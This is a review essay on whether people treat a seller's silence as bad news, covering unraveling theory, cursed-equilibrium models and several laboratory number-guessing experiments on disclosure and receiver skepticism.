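# Do people see through what they are not told? Experimental and field evidence on non-disclosure

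## Why silence should count as bad news, and how skepticism is measured

In verifiable disclosure, a sender who knows the facts may withhold them but cannot misstate them, and a receiver must judge or choose without seeing them. Sellers and their customers are often in this position, because truth-in-advertising laws forbid sellers to lie but often let them say nothing. Around 1980 several economists concluded that a receiver who thinks about why a sender is silent should assume the worst, and that senders who foresee this will disclose nearly everything. If they were right, a government that wants informed consumers need only ban lying and keep disclosure cheap. Researchers have used laboratory games, film releases, food labels and restaurant windows to study whether real receivers think this way.

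An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, uses the example of a restaurant that health inspectors grade B. The owner can post the grade, lie about it and risk discovery, or say nothing and let diners draw their own conclusions. Owners with an A will surely post it, so an empty window suggests a B at best. The owner with a B would rather have diners know her grade than group her with restaurants graded C or lower, so she posts it too. The same reasoning then applies to the owner with a C.

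### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gave this reasoning its general form. The steps are easiest to follow with the whole numbers from 1 to 5, which *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) later used in a laboratory experiment. A computer draws one of the numbers, each equally likely, and shows it only to the sender, who either shows it to the receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher it is.

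Suppose receivers at first treat silence as uninformative and guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Senders with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their number, so they show it. Silence now comes only from senders with 1, 2 or 3, whose average is 2. Once receivers notice this and lower their guess to 2, the sender with a 3 does better by disclosing too. That leaves 1 and 2, so receivers lower their guess to 1.5, and the sender with a 2 discloses as well. This process, which economists call unraveling, ends when only the sender with a 1 is left, because receivers guess 1 whether he shows his number or hides it.

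The steps in the argument need not happen one after another in time. Grossman's own example is a closed box that might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, offered by a seller who, as the buyer knows, has counted them. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and got a better price. By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six. Grossman stresses that the seller may be a monopolist, with no competitor to pressure him into disclosing, and that the buyer may never have dealt with him before. She infers what his silence means from his motives rather than from experience with silent sellers. This is a demanding claim about how people think, and most of the evidence on non-disclosure bears on it in some way.

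Milgrom proved that senders gain nothing by hiding their numbers when receivers reason correctly. Any sender can show his number and have the receiver guess it exactly, so no sender settles for a lower guess. These receivers' guesses, averaged over all senders, must also equal the true average, which is 3. Since no guess is below the sender's number and the two averages are equal, no guess can be above it either, so every guess equals the sender's number.

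Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", which is narrower than distrust. The buyer believes whatever the seller shows, since the seller cannot lie, and lowers her estimate only because the seller chose what to show.

### What the argument takes for granted

Grossman warned that his theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly. Suppose disclosing a number costs the sender as much as he would gain from raising the receiver's guess by 0.75 points. The chain starts as before. Senders with a 4 or 5 gain at least a full point by disclosing when receivers read silence as 3, and a sender with a 3 gains a full point when they read it as 2. But a sender with a 2 would raise the guess only from 1.5 to 2, which is worth less than the cost of disclosing, so he stays silent and the chain stops. The correct guess after silence is then 1.5, and a receiver who guessed 1 would be too skeptical.

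The receiver must also know that the sender has the information. Suppose one sender in five never learned his number and cannot prove that he didn't. A sender with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass for one of them, so the correct guess about a silent sender's number rises to about 2.1. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", so she always notices when the salesman withholds something. Many real omissions are not visible in this way. For example, a salesman who reports only the best few facts from a large pool, a case that Milgrom also models, gives the buyer a message that looks complete.

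Finally, the receiver has to reason about the sender's motives, and senders have to expect her to. If she sticks with her first guess of 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 have no reason to disclose.

Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, gives a longer list of conditions. For instance, quality must run along a single dimension that every buyer values, buyers must know how quality is distributed across the market, and sellers must not interact strategically. Dranove and Jin remark that these assumptions are often strong, and that incomplete disclosure in real markets should not be surprising. It is harder to find out which assumption has failed in a given market.

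### Judging a receiver

There are two standards for how skeptical a receiver in the numbers game should be. The first is the equilibrium guess. In equilibrium, senders and receivers each do the best they can given what the others do. Only senders with a 1 stay silent, so the correct guess after silence is 1. The second standard is the best response, the guess that would have been most accurate given what the senders in the data actually did.

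The equilibrium guess and the best response differ once some senders with better numbers stay silent. Suppose everyone with a 1 or a 2 hides it and everyone else discloses. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so a receiver who makes the equilibrium guess of 1 is half a point too low on average and earns less than one who guesses 1.5. Scoring receivers against 1 would blame them for the senders' departures from the theory as well as their own. The best response is the fair test because it measures only how well receivers read the silence they actually faced. Jin and colleagues use it to calculate how much receivers' mistakes cost them. They work out from the data how often senders disclosed each number, calculate what every possible guess would have earned on average, and measure how much less receivers earned than the best guess would have.

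The best response is calculated from how senders actually behave, and senders may be hiding their 2s because receivers guess too high. If receivers were more skeptical, senders would disclose more. So the best response is a good test of a person's judgment but a poor guide to how much information senders in a market would disclose if everyone judged well.

Experiments use different scales, and a half-point error on a scale of five is not the same thing as a half-point error on a scale of a hundred. A measure without units makes them comparable:

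**Share of the needed correction = (naive estimate − actual estimate) ÷ (naive estimate − best response)**

The naive estimate is the guess a receiver would make if she treated silence as uninformative, or treated facts the sender chose as a random sample. A share of 0% means that receivers made no allowance for the sender's choice, and 100% means that they allowed for it fully. This measure is specific to this report and is not standard in the literature. In the example, the naive estimate is 3 and the best response is 1.5, so receivers who guess 2.25 on average have made half of the needed correction. If the correction were measured against the equilibrium guess of 1 instead, the same receivers would have made only 37.5% of it.

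The share can exceed 100% when receivers are more suspicious than the senders' behavior warrants, and it becomes erratic when the naive estimate and the best response are close together. Because it is an average, it also hides differences between individuals. A share of 50% could mean that everyone guesses 2.25, or that half guess 3 and half guess 1.5. A low share doesn't prove that receivers are naive either, since someone who guesses at random between 1 and 5 will also average 3 without considering why the sender was silent. Jin and colleagues guard against this by looking at receivers' guesses when the number is disclosed, because errors there can't come from misreading silence.

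### Receivers who are partly naive

Most theorists who study receivers between the extremes start from one of two models. One, from *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005), is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to overpay because she forgets that the other bidders' lower offers reflect what they know about the object. In the model, people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A single parameter, χ (chi), measures the strength of this error. It is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to others behaving in the same average way whatever their information.

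Their used-car example illustrates the error. A car priced at $1,000 is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a lemon will sell at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A cursed buyer thinks that with probability χ the offer to sell has nothing to do with the car's condition, in which case the car is good half the time. She therefore values it at $1,500 × χ and buys a lemon if χ is above two thirds.

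For silence the model gives a simple formula:

**estimate = χ × naive estimate + (1 − χ) × correct estimate**

χ ranges from 0 for a fully skeptical receiver to 1 for a fully naive one. If the correct estimate is the best response to what senders did, χ equals 1 minus the share of the needed correction that the receiver makes. A receiver who makes half the correction therefore has a χ of one half.

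The model also explains the senders' behavior. Suppose receivers in the numbers game have χ = 0.5 and senders with 1 and 2 stay silent. The receivers guess halfway between 3 and 1.5, which is 2.25. A sender with a 2 is glad to be silent at that guess, and a sender with a 3 prefers to speak, so nobody wants to change. Half-naive receivers are therefore enough to stop the unraveling, and the senders who hide are behaving sensibly. Eyster and Rabin give a continuous version in which a politician may reveal or conceal past misconduct, measured from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst). Politicians reveal anything below 1 ÷ (1 + χ), so everyone confesses if voters are fully rational, and the worse half keep quiet if voters are fully cursed.

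Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that the silence game falls outside their formal definition, because a sender can announce only his own type. To apply the concept, they have to add the assumption that receivers believe what they are shown. They also suspect that people infer more from an action they have watched than from one they must imagine, which a single fixed χ cannot capture. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, have since extended the framework to games with several stages.

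Level-k reasoning, the other model, sorts people by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player acts at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0, so a level-1 receiver thinks every sender is equally likely to stay silent and guesses 3. As Jin and colleagues point out, a fully cursed receiver holds the same belief. A receiver who thinks further realizes that senders are responding to a guess of 3, expects those with a 4 or 5 to disclose, and guesses about 2 when a sender is silent. In this model, people stop at distinct steps of the unraveling, whereas χ can vary continuously.

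When receivers are fully naive, experimenters cannot distinguish the cursed and level-1 models from guesses alone, but they might be able to from receivers' beliefs about senders. A cursed receiver knows how often senders stay silent overall but is wrong about which ones do, while a level-1 receiver can be wrong about both. Experimenters can measure these beliefs by asking receivers how often they think senders disclosed each number.

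### Silence outside the laboratory

In practice, sellers stay silent for many reasons unrelated to customers' gullibility. The obvious one is the cost of disclosure, which only sellers above some quality threshold will bear. Dranove and Jin observe that hospitals with high rankings often advertise them while average ones stay silent. Some sellers do not know their own quality, and a firm may avoid collecting data so that nobody can later demand to see them. Others withhold a good result because they worry that publishing it would make silence after a later bad one harder to explain.

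The best sellers may not need to disclose at all. Some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to embrace public report cards, and Dranove and Jin attribute this to full beds or regulated prices, which leave a hospital little to gain from a better reputation. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied voluntary hygiene grades in Maricopa County, Arizona, and found that among A-grade restaurants, the stronger ones were less likely to disclose their grade than the weaker ones. They think the most likely explanation involves countersignaling, in which a seller whose quality is evident from other things shows confidence by choosing not to prove it.

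Most of these reasons mean that silence should be read as something milder than "the worst". A diner who assumes that a restaurant with an empty window is "probably a bit below average" might be naive or roughly correct.

Even where silence does hide bad quality, researchers can infer little from sales figures about what customers were thinking. Suppose a restaurant with a C grade posts nothing in its window. One diner never looks for a grade. Another looks, sees none and draws no conclusion. A third understands what the missing grade implies but is hungry enough to eat there anyway. All three order, so their sales look the same, but only the second has made the mistake that disclosure theory rules out. The distinction also matters in practice, because a more prominent card would help the first diner, while the second needs someone to explain what a missing grade implies, or a law requiring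 restaurants to post their grades.

A law that makes disclosure compulsory does not fully separate these cases either. If customers stop going to C restaurants once every grade is on display, they evidently had not worked out the grades beforehand, but they may have either misread the silence or never noticed it. To calculate what share of the needed correction customers made, a researcher needs to know what they believed about the silent sellers, what they would have believed about a seller picked at random, and how good the silent sellers really were. Inspection records can supply the quality, but the researcher has to infer beliefs from purchases, which also depend on price, taste and habit.

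Jin and colleagues say they used a laboratory experiment because the reasons for silence are hard to separate in the field. In their experiment, the sender always knows the number and can show it at no cost, and the receiver knows that a blank screen means the sender chose not to show it.

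## The number-guessing experiment of Jin, Luca and Martin

Jin and colleagues had 324 people, about 70% of them undergraduates, play the five-number game for money in a computer laboratory at Harvard Business School. They played 45 rounds in sessions that averaged 14 people, and the computer re-paired them anonymously before every round. Senders therefore couldn't build a reputation with a particular receiver, and a receiver who saw a blank screen had little except the rules and her idea of the sender's motives to base her guess on.

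Jin and colleagues wrote three versions of the study. The 2015 working paper rests mainly on 212 students at New York University (NYU). The 2018 revision and the 2021 journal article put the Harvard sessions first, and the Harvard figures in the article's online appendix match those in the revision. The versions differ on whether statistics about senders' behavior make receivers more skeptical, which matters to anyone hoping to solve the problem by publishing such statistics.

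### The game and its payoffs

In each round the sender saw the secret number and clicked "report" or "skip". If he reported, the receiver's screen read "The number I received is", followed by the number. If he skipped, the message area stayed blank. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of half a point. The experimenters called the two roles "S Player" and "R Player" and did not mention shops or customers.

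Both players earned units of an experimental currency:

**receiver's payoff = 110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4**

**sender's payoff = 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4**

A receiver earned 110 units for an exact guess, 90 if she was one point off and 57 if she was two points off. The sender's payoff depended only on the guess: he earned 110 if she guessed 5, earned 57 if she guessed 3 and lost 29 if she guessed 1. Players read these amounts from a table, so they did not need to understand the formulas. For most players, 200 units were worth a dollar, so a one-point mistake cost a receiver 10 cents. Players took home $26.60 on average, including $5 for showing up.

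The treatments differed in whether players received feedback after each round and whether they changed roles. One group of 114 people kept the same role for all 45 rounds and received no feedback. Another 120 people also received no feedback, but the computer reassigned their roles each round, so nearly everyone had played both roles by the fifth round. The remaining 90 people had their roles reassigned in the same way, and after each round they saw the true number, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and their own earnings. No group had both fixed roles and feedback.

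### What senders hid and what receivers guessed

Senders disclosed nearly all their 4s and 5s and most of their 3s. They hid about half of their 2s when they got feedback and more than half when they didn't. The table gives Jin and colleagues' averages over all 45 rounds, along with the share of the needed correction, calculated from those averages.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Switching roles, no feedback | Switching roles, feedback |
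|---|---|---|---|
| 1s reported | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2s reported | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| 3s reported | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| 4s reported | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| 5s reported | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average withheld number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Share of the needed correction | 60% | 60% | 84% |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high. A naive receiver would have guessed 3. The numbers that senders withheld in the fixed-role group averaged 1.73, so receivers should have guessed 1.27 points below 3, but their guesses were only 0.76 below it.

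This calculation treats the average withheld number as the best response. The most profitable guess was actually slightly lower, because most withheld numbers were 1s and an occasional large miss reduced the payoff fairly little. Jin and colleagues put it at about 1.62 for the fixed-role group. By that standard receivers made 55% of the needed correction, so the choice of benchmark matters little here.

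The senders who hid their 2s were behaving sensibly given these guesses, which are close to the guess of 2.25 in the half-naive equilibrium of Eyster and Rabin's cursed model. But players behaved less uniformly than in the model. In Jin and colleagues' NYU sessions, 43% of players never reported a 2 and 25% always did.

### What each side believed about the other

After the last round, the experimenters asked players about the other side's behavior. Those who had been senders estimated the average guess that receivers made after silence. In the fixed-role group, their estimates averaged 2.27, and the true average was 2.24. These senders had never seen a guess, so they must have worked out or sensed how receivers would react to silence. Individual estimates varied, but senders acted on them, and about 87% of the decisions in this group fit a policy of reporting any number above the guess the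 sender expected. In the feedback group, senders' estimates averaged 1.62, well below the 45-round average of 1.90 but close to the average of 1.50 in the last 15 rounds, so they were probably answering from recent memory.

Receivers did worse at estimating what percentage of senders had reported each number. In the fixed-role group, they thought on average that senders had reported 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. Someone who overestimates how many 2s and 3s go unreported will overestimate the average withheld number. Receivers whose beliefs implied a higher average for withheld numbers also guessed higher, by about 0.7 points for each point of difference.

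From this it would be natural to conclude that receivers guess too high because they misjudge what senders do. The 2015 paper complicates that account. There Jin and colleagues gave the median answers of the 120 Harvard players who switched roles without feedback, alongside the true rates:

| Number | Median estimate of how often senders reported it | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 43% |
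| 3 | 50% | 78% |
| 4 | 95% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 93% |

A receiver who held these median beliefs and reasoned correctly from them would guess 1.84 after silence, close to the 1.80 average of the numbers withheld in this group. The two figures are close because receivers' mistakes about 2s and 3s were nearly offset by their overestimating how often senders hid 1s and underestimating how often they hid 4s and 5s. Yet this group's actual guesses averaged 2.28.

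So receivers seem to have known roughly which senders stay silent but to have made too little use of that knowledge. Jin and colleagues favored this explanation in 2015. They found that a player's most common guess was on average 0.35 points higher than her own stated beliefs implied. They also had 38 of the NYU players guess a number that they had withheld in an earlier round. People presumably have a fair idea of their own habits as senders, but these players still guessed 0.34 points above the average of the numbers they had withheld. In the later versions of the paper, Jin and colleagues put more weight on mistaken beliefs about senders.

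Both problems may have been present, and the belief questions are not good enough to show how much each contributed. The experimenters did not pay players for accurate answers and asked only once, at the end. Some receivers may not have thought about the senders' choices until they saw the question. Still, the answers are evidence against the simplest versions of both models of naive receivers, cursed and level-1. A fully naive receiver of either kind would give the same reporting rate for every number, but the median answers ranged from 3.5% to 100% depending on the number.

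### Confusion, kindness or naivety

Receivers also guessed wrong when there was nothing to infer. In the fixed-role group, those who had just seen that the number was 1 guessed 1.25 on average, and those who had seen a 5 guessed 4.71. Some players may not have understood the game. Others may have guessed high to be kind to the sender, who loses money if the receiver guesses 1. Confusion or kindness would also raise guesses when the sender stayed silent, and could look like naivety.

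To separate these causes, Jin and colleagues first fitted a model to guesses about disclosed numbers only. In the model, a receiver sometimes guesses at random, which represents confusion, and sometimes gives up part of her earnings because she dislikes being far ahead of the sender. They excluded the few people who got more than three quarters of disclosed numbers wrong (5 of the 57 receivers in the fixed-role group). Among the rest, they estimated that 11% of guesses were random with fixed roles, 8% with switching roles, and 5% with switching roles and feedback. Dislike of being far ahead affected only 3% to 4% of guesses in each group.

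They then applied these estimates to guesses after silence and asked how much naivety they had to add to match the data. They had to add some because random guessing alone does not explain the average guess. If 11% of receivers guess at random, which averages 3, and everyone else gives the best available answer, 1.5, the average guess is about 1.7. Counting the excluded players as random guessers too raises it to 1.8, still well short of 2.24. By their own measure of fit, adding naivety cuts the model's average miss from at least 1.2 points to 0.24 or less. That probably overstates the improvement, because the predictions they print for the model without naivety are identical to those for disclosed numbers, as if receivers had known what the sender was hiding.

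Naivety in the model works like χ in the cursed model. For the fixed-role group as a whole, the estimated weight on the naive belief could be anywhere between 4% and 59%. The range is this wide because receivers could guess only in half points, and 2 is the best available guess for any weight in the range. With feedback, the range is 0.1% to 14%.

Jin and colleagues also estimated the weight for each person, and most of the estimates fell close to one extreme or the other, so the 60% figure does not describe a typical person. If half the fixed-role group guessed 1.5 and the other half guessed 3, the average would be almost exactly the one observed, but nobody would be 60% skeptical. Accordingly, Jin and colleagues write in the published article's abstract that "many" receivers are insufficiently skeptical, whereas in the 2018 abstract they described receivers in general this way.

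The raw guesses are less neatly divided. After silence in the NYU sessions, 20% of guesses were 1, 25% were 1.5, 22% were 2 and 18% were 3, with the rest scattered. But individual players were consistent, as about 74% of the variation in guesses came from differences between players and only 1.5% from changes over the rounds.

The two kinds of receiver also earned very different amounts. At NYU, guessing 1.5 after silence earned 98.5 units on average. Guessing 1 earned only 1.8 units less and guessing 2 earned 2.75 less, so a roughly skeptical receiver had almost no reason to refine her guess. Guessing 3 earned 25.8 units less than guessing 1.5, a loss of about a quarter.

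Low guesses may not always come from inference. Jin and colleagues had 26 NYU players guess a withheld number again when no sender stood to gain or lose by the answer. If players had been guessing higher out of kindness to the sender, their guesses should have fallen. They rose by 0.21 points in the later analysis, and four players went from 1 to 3. Perhaps some people had guessed 1 to punish a sender for hiding the number, without believing 1 was the most likely answer. The sample is small and the rise could be chance, but if the punishment is real, the average guess somewhat overstates receivers' skepticism.

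Risk aversion explains little of the overguessing. A moderately risk-averse receiver would do best to guess about 1.67 instead of 1.62. The experimenters could measure attitudes to risk for 35 of the NYU players, and found no clear relation between those attitudes and the players' guesses.

### What made receivers more skeptical

Feedback helped, though not at once. The share of the needed correction rose over the session in the feedback group and wandered in the fixed-role group:

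| Share of the needed correction | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 57% | 65% | 58% |
| Switching roles, no feedback | 48% | 64% | 69% |
| Switching roles, feedback | 73% | 79% | 98% |

By the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average after silence, and the withheld numbers averaged 1.46. Senders in the feedback group had also adjusted, reporting every 3 and two thirds of their 2s in the final five rounds. Both changes went further in separate feedback sessions at NYU with 34 players. Over the last ten rounds there, senders reported 85% of their 2s, and 82% of guesses after silence were 1.

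Players seem to have learned from feedback on their mistakes. A receiver who found out that she had guessed too high usually guessed lower the next time a sender was silent. Some of that drop would happen even without feedback, because a very high guess tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Jin and colleagues therefore looked separately at players whose last guess had been between 2 and 3. In this group, players who guessed too high and got feedback lowered their next guess by nearly 0.4 points more than fixed-role players who made the same mistake but got no feedback.

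What they learned is less certain. At the end of the session, receivers with feedback still thought on average that senders had reported only 32% of their 2s, when the true figure was 50%. That was the largest gap of any group, and it is larger still if their answers are compared with the last 15 rounds. A receiver can learn from experience that blank screens go with low numbers without asking why the sender kept quiet. Many receivers in this experiment could not work out the answer without feedback, as Grossman's buyer can, but could learn it by being wrong repeatedly.

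If skepticism develops this way, it should vary by product. Jin and colleagues suggest that buyers may learn what a seller's silence means about whether a cereal is crunchy or a T-shirt keeps its color, because they discover the truth soon after paying. Buyers can't taste how much fat is in a salad dressing or see a restaurant's kitchen after a meal, so they should find it harder to learn what silence about fat or hygiene means.

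Several other things that might be expected to help did little or nothing. The most surprising of these was experience as a sender. Players who switched roles spent about half their rounds as senders and often hid low numbers themselves, yet they interpreted other people's silence as generously as players who had only been receivers. Over the whole session, both groups made 60% of the correction. In the table above, the switchers seem to have been improving by the end, but the statistical evidence for a difference in trend is weak.

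Larger rewards didn't help receivers either. After the 45 rounds, everyone in the fixed-role group played once more at ten times the usual rate against a computer that repeated some earlier player's decision. Receivers fell 9.3% short of the most they could have expected to earn, compared with 10.5% before, a difference that could easily be chance. Senders did improve, from 5.5% to 3.4%, so higher stakes could change behavior in this game. But the stakes were still small, and each of the 57 receivers made only one guess. Receivers in this group exchanged 250 units for a dollar, so a one-point mistake cost 80 cents instead of 8. We can infer little from this about how carefully the same people would think about something left out of the description of a house they wanted to buy.

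Receivers might also have guessed high because they thought senders were erratic or careless. To test this, Jin and colleagues paired some of the NYU players with a computer sender and told them that it would report whenever reporting raised its earnings, given how the other participants were guessing. These players' usual guess fell by only 0.10 points, so telling them that the sender was self-interested and competent was evidently not enough to stop them guessing high.

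The evidence on publishing statistics is mixed. In the 2015 paper, 34 NYU players saw a table of how often the senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which is enough to calculate the average withheld number. When they guessed again at a number withheld earlier, they guessed 0.17 points lower than usual. In the next five rounds, senders reported 74% of their 2s, up from 46%. Jin and colleagues wrote that such a summary "may go a long way" toward correcting buyers' beliefs, and compared it to the ratings in *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine.

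The 210 Harvard players who switched roles later saw the same kind of table, and it had no measurable effect. Among those without feedback, guesses after silence averaged 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw it and 2.17 in the five rounds after. Among those with feedback, the average rose from 1.43 to 1.61, a change in the wrong direction but again within the range of chance. The Harvard result deserves more weight than the improvement in guesses at NYU because it comes from six times as many people and compares ordinary rounds with ordinary rounds. The NYU result compares one guess with each player's most common earlier guess and barely passes a one-sided significance test. The table may still have a modest benefit, especially since it also brought guesses closer to the best response in the sessions with ten numbers.

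Players may guess worse with a partial summary than with none. Some NYU players saw only the average of the numbers that senders had disclosed. They could learn little from it about the withheld numbers, and the gap between their guesses and the best response grew from 0.55 points to 0.70.

### A longer scale and the limits of the experiment

With only five numbers, a half-point error is an eighth of the range, so the result might depend on the short scale. Jin and colleagues therefore had 84 more people at Harvard play with numbers from 1 to 10, switching roles and receiving no feedback. The pattern was the same, with senders reporting 13% of their 1s, 41% of their 3s, 84% of their 5s and 98% of their 10s. Withheld numbers averaged 2.62 and receivers guessed 3.42. The gap of 0.80 is wider in points than in the shorter game, but a naive receiver would now guess 5.5, so receivers made 72%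 of the needed correction. In the original game at NYU, also without feedback, they made 67%. A range of 60% to 72% summarizes behavior in this game better than a single figure does.

Most of the players were young and at university. Jin and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of naivety conservative, because people with some college education probably reason better about such problems than the average shopper. The Harvard laboratory also admits non-students, and only 55% of the 120 players who switched roles without feedback were undergraduates.

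The effect of the abstract setting is harder to assess, because it could push the result either way. Players have no everyday experience with secret numbers to draw on, but a diner who would play this game badly may have learned from friends or newspapers that restaurants with good grades like to show them. On the other hand, players can't miss that a number has been withheld, whereas a diner may never notice a missing grade card, so actual customers could easily be less skeptical than these players.

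Bad guessing cost receivers a modest amount of money on average. In rounds where the sender stayed silent, receivers earned 10% to 13% less than they would have with the best guess, and 21% to 26% less than they would have if unraveling had been complete. Part of the second shortfall also affects receivers who interpret silence well. Senders hide their 2s because other people guess 3, so a careful receiver who guesses 1.5 is half a point off whether the number is 1 or 2.

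## Variations on the number-guessing game meant to raise skepticism

Repeated feedback made receivers in the number game skeptical, but people reading a food label or walking past a restaurant rarely get any. Three experiments tested whether other changes to the game could make silence easier to interpret. They kept the numbers from 1 to 5 and the payoffs that Jin and colleagues used, gave players fixed roles and no feedback, and changed one feature at a time. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth) described the game as a restaurant's choice to display its hygiene rating and, in a separate version, let receivers chat before guessing. *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) had two senders compete for each receiver. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) gave two numbers to each sender, who could show one and hide the other.

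Each study had a control group that played without any of these changes. The arrows in the table run from the control group to the changed game. The shares are calculated as they were for the original game.

| Change to the game | Average withheld number | Average guess after silence | Share of the needed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with another receiver | 1.96 → 1.96 | 2.26 → 2.23 | 71% → 74% |
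| Restaurant labels | 1.96 → 1.82 | 2.26 → 2.19 | 71% → 69% |
| A rival sender | 1.85 → 1.62 | 2.29 → 2.23 | 62% → 55% |
| A second number | 1.79 → 1.87 | 2.25 → 2.58 | 62% → 37% |

None of the changes lowered receivers' guesses by more than chance could explain, and the second number raised them. Some changes affected senders, though, which can benefit receivers even if they become no more skeptical.

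### Familiar labels and a second opinion

Montero and Sheth recruited 303 people at the University of Nottingham and matched each sender with two receivers, who stayed together for all 30 rounds. In the restaurant version, the sender was a "Restaurant Owner" who could display a rating card like those in British restaurant windows. Students see these cards where they eat, so Montero and Sheth expected the setting to make it more obvious that an owner with a good rating would show it.

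In the chat version, the wording stayed neutral, but the two receivers had 60 seconds to talk before each guess, which they then made separately. Earlier experiments had found that talking helps people avoid some errors in reasoning about probability, and a receiver who understood what non-disclosure implied could explain it to the other.

Receivers used the chat in 53% of the rounds in which the sender was silent, but nearly two thirds of their messages were greetings or had nothing to do with the game. About a quarter were about what they or their partner would guess, and only 70 of the 2,302 gave a reason why a sender might keep quiet. Pairs who had exchanged more of these messages guessed lower, by about 0.07 points per message. This link is only marginally significant, and the people who wrote such messages may already have been skeptical. Montero and Sheth point out that a receiver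 with the right argument couldn't prove it to her partner, because neither of them ever learned the hidden number.

The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. Receivers in the control group guessed 0.3 points too high. Allowing for chance, chat could have lowered guesses by up to about 0.2 points and the restaurant labels by up to about 0.3. Still, neither change had the large effect one might expect if the abstract game had simply confused receivers.

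Montero and Sheth also tested whether receivers misjudge what senders do or fail to use what they know, a question Jin and colleagues had left open. After every five rounds, they asked receivers how often senders had disclosed each number and paid them for accurate answers. Across all versions, receivers' answers implied that withheld numbers averaged 2.15. The true average was 1.92 and receivers guessed 2.22, so mistaken beliefs accounted for about three quarters of the error. Receivers knew that senders hid their low numbers, but they underestimated how often senders disclosed the middle and high ones.

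Sheth asked the same questions in the competition experiment, where mistaken beliefs explained only about 30% of the control group's error. Their answers implied an average of 1.99, fairly close to the true 1.85, but the receivers guessed 2.29. Both problems appear in both experiments, and their relative size varies too much to say which matters more.

### A rival sender

In Sheth's competition game, the receiver saw two senders' messages side by side, guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred. The computer then selected the preferred sender with 75% probability and the other with 25%. The receiver's pay depended on her guess of the selected sender's number, and the unselected sender earned nothing. Sheth expected competition to help because senders might disclose more in order to be chosen, and a blank might look more suspicious next to a disclosed number than alone.

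Among the 173 participants, competition raised the disclosure of 2s from 25% to 41%, of 3s from 71% to 85% and of 4s from 91% to 98%. Senders had good reason to disclose, because receivers nearly always preferred a sender who disclosed to one who didn't. Senders who showed a 2 while their rival stayed silent were chosen 74 times out of 78. With or without a rival, senders expected an average guess of about 2.2 after silence, so they evidently disclosed more to be chosen, not because they expected more skepticism.

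However, receivers guessed about the same for a blank whether the other sender had shown a number or also stayed silent. Since competing senders withheld worse numbers, these unchanged guesses were off by 0.62 points instead of 0.44. Receivers still earned more than in the control group because they had to guess less often. They seem to have been better off even when Sheth left out the benefit of choosing between senders, though that comparison is only marginally significant.

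Competition may do less for naive buyers in a real market. Receivers in the experiment earned money for accuracy, so a disclosed 2 was worth more to them than an unknown number. A shopper wants a good product, and if she thinks silent sellers average 2.2, she will prefer a silent seller to one who discloses a 2. A seller with a 2 then has no reason to disclose, however many rivals he has. Sheth contrasts the result with an earlier study by Jin, which found that in relatively competitive areas, American health insurers became less likely over time to disclose their quality through the main accrediting body.

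### Two numbers from one sender

Farina and Leccese started from the idea that receivers fail at contingent thinking, or working through possible situations one by one, including those that did not occur. To interpret a blank screen, a receiver has to ask what the sender would have done with a 5, then with a 4, and so on, and rule out the numbers he would have shown. She may know that senders like to show high numbers and still not take this step. In other experiments, people have done better at such problems when the presentation drew their attention to all the relevant possibilities.

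The second number was meant to make receivers more skeptical. The computer drew two independent numbers, and the sender could show both, one or neither. A receiver who sees a 4 next to the words "No message" has an example of what this sender does with a good number, which she can use to interpret the missing one. In Sheth's game, the number next to the blank came from someone else, so it was little evidence about the silent sender. If receivers only need a reminder that disclosure is a choice, they should be most skeptical when they see one number and not the other.

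Farina and Leccese tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland, half of whom played the two-number game. Over 50 rounds, senders showed exactly one number 37% of the time. In 87% of these cases, the hidden number was no higher than the one shown. But receivers' guesses about the hidden number averaged 2.60, compared with 2.56 when the sender showed nothing. When the visible number was a 3, 4 or 5, receivers guessed much as they did when the sender showed neither number.

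In the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese also paid receivers to state how likely each possible hidden number was. These beliefs averaged 1.99 in the ordinary game, 2.36 when a sender with two numbers showed neither, and 2.44 when he showed one. Receivers thought it quite possible that the hidden number was higher than the visible one.

Farina and Leccese describe guesses in both games as close to 3, which exaggerates how naive receivers were. It also obscures a drop in how much of the needed correction they made, from 62% with one number to 37% with two. Part of the shortfall in both games arose because receivers could guess only whole numbers, so the best available guess was 2. Measured against 2, receivers made 75% of the correction with one number and 42% with two, so the drop remains. Receivers in the two-number game had to make two guesses every round, which perhaps left them with less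 attention for each.

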